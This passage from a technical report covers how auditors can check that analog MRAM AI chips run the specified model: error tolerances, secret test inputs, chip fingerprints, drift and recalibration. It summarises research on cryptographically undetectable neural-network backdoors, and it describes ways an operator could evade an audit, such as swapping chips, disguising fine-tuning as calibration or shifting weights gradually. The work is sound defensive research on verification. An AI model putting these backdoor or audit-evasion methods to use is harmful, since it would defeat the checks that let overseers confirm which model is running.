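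Their results show that the location of wrong bits matters. Without faults, their simulated digit classifier was only 69% accurate. Flipping 5% of all its bits at random reduced this to 66.25%. They then confined the faults to one small region at a time. Flipping up to 90% of the bits in a region of the first layer left accuracy at about 61%. Doing the same in the last layer reduced it to 17%, although that whole layer holds only 840 of the network's 58,920 weights.

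If an audit allows 2% of writes to fail, a chip with a million bits could pass with 20,000 wrong bits, which may be harmless if they are random but not if someone has chosen them. The auditor can reduce the allowance by having the mismatched cells rewritten and reading them again. If failures are independent, two rounds of rewriting would leave about eight wrong bits in a million (0.02³). Permanently defective cells would remain, and the auditor could check where they are and which weights they affect.

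The auditor can also measure a chip's errors before it goes into use, as Yousuf and Lueker-Boden do for each analog chip. If the auditor does this with known test weights before the operator loads the model, later tests need to allow only for the 0.1% difference between repeated readings of a cell, instead of the 5% variation between dies.

In the column with 1,024 weights, aligned deviations of 5% would shift the output by 51 units, while aligned deviations of 0.1% would shift it by only 1, less than the 1.6 units that random variation of 5% typically causes. In practice the reduction would be smaller because converters add their own errors, and smaller still on memories whose errors change with every write.

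### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a secret change to the input activates. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in neural networks are impossible to detect in any practical amount of time.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. Random tests don't reveal the backdoor because altered applications practically never occur by chance.

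The paper has two main results, which give the auditor different kinds of access:

- **The auditor sees only answers.** A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered versions differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.
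- **The auditor sees everything.** For certain networks with one hidden layer, a trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. One version of the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

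The first result limits what an auditor can learn from a chip's answers, but comparing the chip with the weight file would still work. The backdoor adds computation to the network, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it from someone who reads the weights, so an auditor with a trusted specification would see that the network had changed.

The second result is harder to counter because the first layer of these networks consists of random numbers that training never changes. No particular values are correct, so an auditor can check only whether the numbers look as if they came from the right distribution. The backdoor is a pattern in these numbers that no efficient test can detect.

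*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to deep networks, if the first layer is again random and fixed and the later layers meet certain conditions. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the altered network from an honest one. If the first layer turns n inputs into m outputs, the total variation distance between the altered and honest networks is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million inputs and 100 outputs that is 0.01, so any test would flag the altered network at most about one percentage point more often than the honest one.

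They also report a weakness in the 2022 paper that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. In its construction based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even better than the backdoor does. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key gives its owner less power than it seemed to.

In all these cases, the trainer plants the backdoor before anyone writes the weights to a chip. If the weight file contains a backdoor, a chip that matches the file is running the specified model and will correctly pass the audit. Finding the backdoor would be a separate task. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest preventing backdoors during training, for example by having the verifier supply the random numbers.

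### Could device variation hide a backdoor?

Device variation might play the same role as randomness in these proofs. An auditor who knows only the distribution of errors in an honestly run analog chip has no exact effective weights to compare against, much like an auditor of a random first layer. No published work appears to make this connection, so what follows is conjecture.

The closest result comes from Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, who study ordinary trained image classifiers on digital hardware. A trained network has fixed weights, so they create a distribution by adding random noise to some of them. The noise is small enough that, under their assumptions, the noisy classifier gives the same answers as the original. They prove that a backdoored version is then as hard to tell from the merely noisy one as it is to solve a problem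 called sparse PCA detection. That problem is to decide which of two distributions produced a set of samples:

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

In one case, the noise has the same variance in every direction. In the other, it has slightly more variance, by an amount θ, along a secret direction v that involves only a few of the coordinates. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method can tell the two cases apart when θ is small enough.

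In experiments with three types of network and three sets of images, existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The backdoored classifiers lost about 1.5 to 8 points of accuracy on normal images.

An audit that accepts any chip within the normal range of device variation has in effect accepted the noisy network as honest, which is the starting point of this proof. The conjecture is therefore plausible for a memory that can store finely graded weights. But there are several reasons to doubt that it would carry over to MRAM:

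- The proof needs small, precise changes to the weights, and one-bit cells can't store them.
- It assumes independent, normally distributed noise. Yan and colleagues note that manufacturing variation is partly correlated between cells, so an artificial pattern might stand out.
- The auditor in the proof never sees the noise separately. An auditor who measured the chip before the model was loaded could subtract its fixed errors, and a hidden pattern would then have only the read noise to hide in.
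- The proof describes what happens as layers become very wide. It doesn't guarantee that a backdoor in a 128-row array would be undetectable.

The third point depends on a trustworthy measurement, so the conjecture gives the auditor another reason to measure each chip early.

### What unpredictable tests can catch

If the operator knows the test inputs in advance, a good result shows only that the chip handles those inputs correctly. The auditor should choose the inputs at random and keep them secret until the test. The operator then can't prepare for particular inputs, and any change that affects a substantial share of possible inputs will probably show up. This applies to both inputs for single arrays and questions for the whole model.

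Random inputs don't help against a secret trigger. If the trigger is a particular 64-bit pattern, a billion random inputs have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of including it. No realistic number of extra tests would make finding it likely, so the auditor still has to compare the stored bits with the weight file.

### Gaps outside the arrays

Even a perfect check of the memory cells leaves other parts of the computation unchecked, including the calibration of the chip's converters. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) treats converter settings as values that designers tune to reduce errors. If nobody audits these settings, the operator can change the computed function without touching a memory cell. Repeating the calibration, as described earlier, limits such changes, provided the two parties agreed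 on the procedure in advance.

Lillis and colleagues also describe attacks on the circuits that monitor errors and set how much imprecision is allowed. A built-in check is therefore useful to an auditor only if the operator can't change its limits or its reports.

The other gaps concern which hardware the auditor is testing. A separate processor could run the specified model and produce the correct answers while the chip does something else or nothing at all. The operator could also show the auditor one chip and use another. The substitution could happen before the operator receives the hardware, and Lillis and colleagues consider counterfeit parts the main threat in the supply chain. More accurate measurements of the arrays would not solve these problems. The auditor needs evidence that ties the answers to a particular chip, and the chip's fixed errors may provide some of it.

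## Building chips that can be checked and rechecking them in use

Designers of MRAM analog processors can make later audits easier in two ways. They can make the arithmetic precise enough to match the specification bit for bit, but the chip will then be slower, larger or less energy-efficient. Or they can accept the analog errors and build in ways to measure them, in which case the auditor has to repeat some measurements whenever the chip changes.

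### Reading fewer rows at a time

A column adds up the errors of all its active cells, so activating fewer rows at a time gives more accurate sums. The chip then needs several readings to cover the whole column, and digital circuits add the results.

The table gives the estimated share of wrong integers for a column with 128 rows, using the 5% device variation and 170% TMR of the earlier rounding example. The estimates assume perfect wires and ADCs, and that each cell is equally likely to be "on" or "off". The earlier formula assumed that exactly half the cells were "on", which underestimates errors when only a few rows are active, because most errors then occur when nearly all the active cells are "on". The table's last column is for an ideal cell that passes no current when it is "off".

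| Active rows | Readings per column | Wrong integers, ordinary cells | Wrong integers, no "off" current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.5% | 1 in 76,000 |
| 4 | 32 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 26 million |
| 2 | 64 | 1 in 470,000 | Practically none |

The number of sums the chip computes determines whether this is exact enough. A chip with 8,064 columns, like Samsung's, would produce about 516,000 partial sums if it used every column once and read two rows at a time. With ordinary cells, about one of those sums would be wrong, so a bit-level check would often fail. With ideal cells and four active rows, the chance of any error would be only 1%. Bit-level checks would then be practical, but each column would need 32 readings instead of one.

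### Cells with more contrast

The STRIDe design by Ahmed and Gupta comes close to removing the "off" current. Each cell has two branches, each with a junction, and the two junctions are always in opposite states. When the read voltage arrives, the branch with the lower resistance charges faster. This turns on a transistor in the other branch, which keeps the first branch switched off. In simulation, one branch carries about 22 microamperes and the other about 3 nanoamperes, a ratio of roughly 8,000. The ordinary cells they compared had a ratio of about 5.

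Ahmed and Gupta simulated an image classifier with one-bit weights, which was 88.05% accurate in software.

| Cell | Accuracy, 8 active rows | Accuracy, 16 active rows |
|---|---|---|
| One junction, with a dummy column | 45.83% | 12.52% |
| Two junctions | 79.43% | 19.52% |
| STRIDe-I | 87.61% | 85.23% |
| STRIDe-II | 87.45% | 86.67% |

A STRIDe-I cell is three times as large as a one-junction cell, but the array with its readout circuits is only 16.3% larger because converters and subtractors take up most of the space. The array uses 12.6% more energy and takes 16.3% longer.

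The sums can be inexact even when the chip's accuracy is close to the software's. The "on" current of a STRIDe-I cell varies by about 12%. With eight active rows, about 4% of the integers would be wrong by the calculation used for the first table, compared with 20% for the one-junction cell under the same manufacturing variation. An auditor could set a tighter tolerance for such a chip but could not demand identical bits.

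Differential readout, the method described earlier for cancelling power-supply interference, is more developed. *A Fully Row/Column-Parallel In-Memory Computing Macro in Foundry MRAM* reports two working 256-kilobit arrays that use it, though the method doesn't cancel the differences between cells.

### Weights with several bits

A one-bit cell can't hold a 4-bit weight, so Ahmed and Gupta spread each weight over four arrays. They also feed in each 4-bit input one bit at a time, which gives 16 partial results. Digital circuits multiply each result by its place value, from 1 to 64, so an error of one unit in the top position changes the total by 64. Splitting a weight makes each cell easy to read, but the total is guaranteed to be exact only if all 16 partial results are.

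The alternative is to store more bits in a cell. *Input Sparsity Aware In-Memory Computing Macro Based on SOT-MRAM Multi-Level Cell* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell with two junctions of different sizes, which give it four levels. Each cell also has a partner, fixed at the lowest level, that conducts whenever the input is 0. A zero input and a zero weight then produce the same current, so the "off" cells no longer make the sum ambiguous.

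A column in this simulated design has 193 possible sums, but its readout has only 24 codes, most of which cover eight sums each. Even a chip with perfect cells would therefore not return the exact sum, but it would match the digital specification bit for bit if the specification included the same rounding.

### Digital arithmetic inside the memory

*A lossless and fully parallel spintronic compute-in-memory macro for artificial intelligence chips* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 64-kilobit STT-MRAM array that avoids analog sums. Each cell outputs a digital 1 only if its stored bit and its input are both 1, and digital adders count the ones. According to *New non-volatile digital compute-in-memory chip marks progress* (Lin, 2025), the team has built the chip, and it needs no ADCs.

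The array multiplies 4-, 8-, 12- or 16-bit numbers without loss. Going from 4 to 16 bits raises the time per calculation from 7.4 to 29.6 nanoseconds and cuts efficiency from 112.3 to 7.02 trillion operations per second per watt. The 4-bit efficiency corresponds to about 1,800 trillion one-bit operations per second per watt, since each 4-bit multiplication contains 16 of them. Wang, Gao and colleagues' analog design reaches about 6,400 trillion in simulation. This suggests that exact arithmetic takes three to four times as much energy as analog, though the comparison is rough because only the exact chip has been built.

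Much of the extra energy in a digital design goes into addition, which an analog column does by joining currents. *A Hybrid-Domain Floating-Point Compute-in-Memory Architecture for Efficient Acceleration* (2025) estimates that the adder tree uses 44% of the energy in a fully digital design based on ordinary memory cells. A partly analog version was 1.53 times as efficient. Digital logic also takes space. Lu, Mani and Do (2023), in *A 129.83 TOPS/W Area Efficient Digital SOT/STT MRAM*, propose a cell with 11 transistors for a 4-bit weight, while four ordinary STT-MRAM cells need four transistors in total. Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully-Parallel Digital MRAM Computing-in-Memory Macro*, also name the large amount of logic as a main drawback of digital designs.

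*CRAM-ER* (2026) describes a compromise in which logic inside the MRAM does all the multiplications and most of the additions, and a small digital adder tree does the rest. The network's accuracy is "near-lossless", but the circuit corrects only some of the MRAM's errors. The results are therefore not exact, and an auditor would still need to check them within a tolerance.

With a fully digital array, the auditor can run the specification on another computer and compare hashes. A failed write or a broken adder would still cause a mismatch, but the auditor would not need to allow any tolerance for a working chip.

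### Features that make analog errors easier to audit

If a designer keeps the analog sums, the most useful addition may be a port that reads single cells without using the operator's software. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable Physical Unclonable Function based on SOT-MRAM Chips*, built a 128-kilobit memory chip that can switch its cells between digital and analog access, and used the analog mode to measure the electrical resistance at every address.

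An audit port would also have to stop the operator from altering its output. For example, the chip could hash its stored bits together with a random number from the auditor. The operator then couldn't reuse an old hash, and the hash wouldn't reveal the weights. No such port appears to exist on an analog AI chip.

The calibration settings need protection too, and a digital signature could provide it. This is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone with the matching public key can check. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on hardware for verifying AI agreements, describes how some processors already run only firmware (low-level control software) that the manufacturer has signed. Some of these processors also refuse older versions. An analog chip could apply the same rules to its calibration settings. Each signed file would name one chip and carry a version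 number, so the operator couldn't load another chip's settings or return to old ones.

Spare test columns would hold known weights that never change. If the output of every column, including the test columns, rises by 2%, the cause is probably temperature or the power supply. If the test columns stay the same while others change, the auditor should suspect altered weights or a local fault. Two test columns for every 128 would increase the number of cells by about 1.6%. The closest published design is Rahman and Burleson's watermark, which exists only in simulation.

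Petrie and Aarne propose a more ambitious system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A separate guarantee processor would monitor an AI accelerator's activity and check it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both would either show signs of tampering or respond to it by permanently disabling the accelerator. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor would have direct access to the data entering and leaving the accelerator, so its checks wouldn't depend on trusting the accelerator's internal operation.

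Such a processor, placed beside an analog chip, could store the chip's record, send it test inputs at random times and report only whether the readings were within tolerance. It would also make it harder for an operator to show the auditor one chip and use another. Petrie and Aarne wrote about digital accelerators in large data centres. They estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development, but analog MRAM has no such stock of older chips to replace.

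| Feature | Most advanced example |
|---|---|
| High-contrast cells | Simulation |
| Differential readout | Working 256-kilobit MRAM arrays |
| Digital arithmetic in MRAM | Working 64-kilobit array |
| Access to single cells | Working 128-kilobit memory chip, with no protection against a dishonest operator |
| Signed settings | In use for firmware on digital processors |
| Spare test columns | Simulation of similar watermark columns |
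| Guarantee processor | Proposal |

### Making a chip record

No published procedure covers chip records for analog MRAM. The nearest model is the way engineers register the fingerprints of ordinary memory chips. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) measured 23 microcontrollers at −15, 0, 25, 40 and 80 °C and read each of 16,384 memory cells 100 times at each temperature. A record for an analog chip could follow similar steps:

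1. **Measure the empty chip.** Before the operator loads a model, an independent laboratory writes every cell to one state and then the other, and measures both. The manufacturer has the equipment to do this, but the auditor may not trust it if it is also the operator or a close partner.
2. **Repeat at several temperatures.** The range should cover the conditions the chip will meet in use. With 100 readings at each point, the average gives the fixed error and the spread gives the read noise.
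3. **Load the model.** The auditor compares the stored bits with the weight file, then measures the arrays' outputs for a set of secret inputs.
4. **Store the conditions with the results.** The record includes the serial number, date, temperatures, supply voltage, defective cells and calibration settings.
5. **Sign the record.** The laboratory and the auditor each sign a hash of the whole file and keep their own copies, so neither the operator nor one of the signers can change it unnoticed.

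The record can be much larger than the model. Samsung's processor has about 16.5 million junctions. Recording two bytes for each junction in each state at five temperatures would take 330 megabytes, about 2,600 times the size of the stored weights. Recording one effective weight per stored weight at each temperature would take about 10 megabytes, but that record would describe only the model on the chip at the time.

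The auditor should measure the array twice, once with calibration on and once with it off. If someone later changes the calibration, the measurements taken with it off will still be valid.

### Identifying a chip by its errors

A physical unclonable function (PUF) uses accidental manufacturing differences as a fingerprint. The auditor sends a challenge, such as a choice of columns to read, and compares the chip's response with a stored one.

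The two best-documented MRAM examples get most of their differences from random stored bits. In *Experimental Realization of Physical Unclonable Function Chip Utilizing Spintronic Memories* (2025), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used a 1-kilobit SOT-MRAM chip. They applied a write voltage so weak that only about half the cells switched, and small differences between the cells helped determine which ones did. They then rewrote each cell firmly in the state it had reached. A challenge picks 16 of the 32 columns, and the response is 1 or 0 depending on whether those columns or the other 16 carry more current. The responses had no bit errors at temperatures up to 102 °C, and responses from different chips differed in 49.89% of their bits on average, almost the ideal 50%.

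Wang, Jiang and colleagues used a similar method on their larger chip. Its average bit error rate was 0.00329% with the firm rewrite and about 1.6% without it. Two chips would typically differ in 64 bits of a 128-bit response, while a chip would differ from its own record in only about two bits, even without the rewrite. A rule that accepts up to 20 differences would therefore practically never confuse two chips.

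These fingerprints are reliable but poorly suited to an audit. The owner can create a new one at any time, which is useful for replacing a stolen key but not for tracking a chip. Someone who can read the bits could probably write them to another chip. The cells that hold the fingerprint can't hold the model at the same time.

Using the fixed differences in conductance between cells as a fingerprint could avoid these problems. At the 5% variation and 0.1% repeatability that Carletti and colleagues measured, a cell on another chip would have about a 3% chance of being within 0.3% of the recorded value. If cells vary independently, the chance that ten would all match is less than one in 100 trillion. The fingerprint should also survive a rewrite, because each cell returned to nearly the same resistance after every write. This is an inference from measurements of single cells, and nobody appears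 to have tested such a fingerprint on a working MRAM processor.

*Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) lists temperature, supply voltage and ageing as causes of bit errors in a chip's fingerprint. It recommends using only the bits that prove stable when the chip is registered.

The larger weakness is that an operator can measure the fingerprint too. Lillis and colleagues point out that PUFs don't stop an adversary from learning a memristor array's fingerprint by probing it, and so provide only "lightweight security". An operator who knew all the cells' conductances could simulate the chip, including its errors, on a digital computer. The auditor would need to receive the readings through a protected port, or have an enclosure that keeps the operator from probing the cells. Zhang and colleagues found that machine-learning programs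 could predict only about half of their chip's responses, no better than guessing, but those programs were given only challenges and responses, not access to the cells.

### How long a measurement stays valid

The conductance of a resistive memory cell can drift within hours. *VeRA+* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated this drift with a statistical model and then added a small digital correction. The table shows the average accuracy of ResNet-20 classifying small photographs into 100 classes, ResNet-50 classifying ImageNet images, and the language model BERT-base recognizing paraphrases.

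| Time since writing | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 68.84% | 76.09% | 90.10% |
| 1 hour | 48.85% | 33.45% | 89.87% |
| 1 day | 35.21% | 0.72% | 89.55% |
| 10 years | 9.09% | 0.11% | 88.76% |
| 10 years, corrected | 66.91% | 70.33% | 90.05% |

An audit of the uncorrected ResNet-50 chip would be out of date within an hour. BERT-base would still perform almost as well after ten years, though its individual answers could change more than its accuracy does.

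Newer cells may be much more stable. *High-accuracy inference using HfOxSy/HfS2 Memristors* (2025) reports less than 3% drift, compared with up to 30% over the same period in a model based on thousands of older resistive cells. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) also reports greatly reduced drift in phase-change memory, though conductance still depends on temperature.

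MRAM should do better, because a magnet's direction doesn't relax gradually. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report that their chip retains data for more than 10 years and that its cells withstand more than 10¹⁴ writes. But data retention doesn't show that each cell's conductance stays within 0.1% of its recorded value for ten years, as a precise chip record would require, because retention only means that the bits don't flip. The converters and transistors can also age even if the junctions don't.

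Temperature is the more immediate problem. In Wang, Jiang and colleagues' chip, the resistance of the write transistors rose with temperature, but the resistance of the metal strip beside the junction hardly changed. If the read transistors behave the same way, the column currents will change with temperature even if the junctions are stable. The auditor should therefore use the record made at the nearest temperature and check the test columns first.

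Temperature also affects writing. *Approximate MRAM* (2021) found that write failures in commercial chips rose with temperature, and that errors at lower temperatures also appeared at higher ones. For such chips, a write test at the highest permitted temperature would reveal most weak cells. Other designs may behave differently. In Wang, Jiang and colleagues' chip, heat reduced the current needed to switch a cell but raised the resistance of the write path, so the two effects partly cancelled.

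### How recalibration can invalidate an audit

*VeRA+* applies its correction without rewriting the resistive cells. A digital memory holds small sets of correction values, and a timer selects the set that matches the chip's age. An auditor who reads only the cells would miss a switch between sets.

In an earlier paper, *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) calculated new corrections from ten sample images. DoRA is a variant of LoRA, the fine-tuning method described earlier. The corrections brought each layer's outputs closer to those of the digital network and restored ResNet-50 to 69.53% accuracy on ImageNet. They amounted to only 2.34% of the network's parameters, but that is still more than half a million numbers.

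Suppose the cell in the 2×2 crossbar that should hold a 4 has drifted to 3.8, so the second output for the input (1, 2) is 9.6 instead of 10. Adding a correction of 0.2 to the effective weight restores the output to 10, but a dishonest operator could instead subtract 0.8, which makes the effective weight 3 and the output 8. The cell's conductance is the same in both cases. Developers already use LoRA and DoRA to give models new behaviour, so an operator could install a fine-tuned model and call it a calibration.

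The auditor's options for preventing this depend on when the operator calculates the corrections. The sets of corrections in *VeRA+* exist before the chip goes into use, so the auditor can test and sign all of them, though the timer must be trustworthy too. Corrections calculated later depend on how the cells have drifted, so nobody can approve their exact values in advance. The auditor can instead repeat the calculation with agreed samples, or test the corrected chip on secret inputs before signing the new values.

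Some designs may adjust their own settings. StorageNewsletter's *NVM Non-Idealities Mitigation Solution Using Cell-Clustered Calibration* (2025) describes a design that calibrates small groups of cells locally, with an adaptive version that makes MRAM more resilient to temperature. The specification for such a chip must include the rule that chooses the settings, and the chip should log the settings it used.

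| Event | What may have changed | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Stored bits and failed writes | All the bits, then a sample of array outputs |
| Recalibration | Offsets and digital corrections | The signed settings, then secret inputs with calibration on |
| Temperature outside the recorded range | Currents and converter readings | Test columns, then a new record at that temperature |
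| Ageing | Damaged junctions, transistors and converters | Test columns regularly, and the full record if they shift |

The test columns can help show how often to repeat the full measurement. If they shift by 0.02% a month and the tolerance is 0.1%, the record will stay accurate enough for about five months. Some tests should also happen at random times, so that the operator can't restore the right model just before each one.

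Updating the record could let an operator change the model gradually without being detected. If the auditor makes a new record every month and accepts any change of up to 0.1% from the last one, an operator could shift a weight by 3.6% over three years without failing a test, provided the memory's weights are finely adjustable. The auditor should compare each new record with the first one as well as the latest, and investigate any total change larger than normal ageing can explain.
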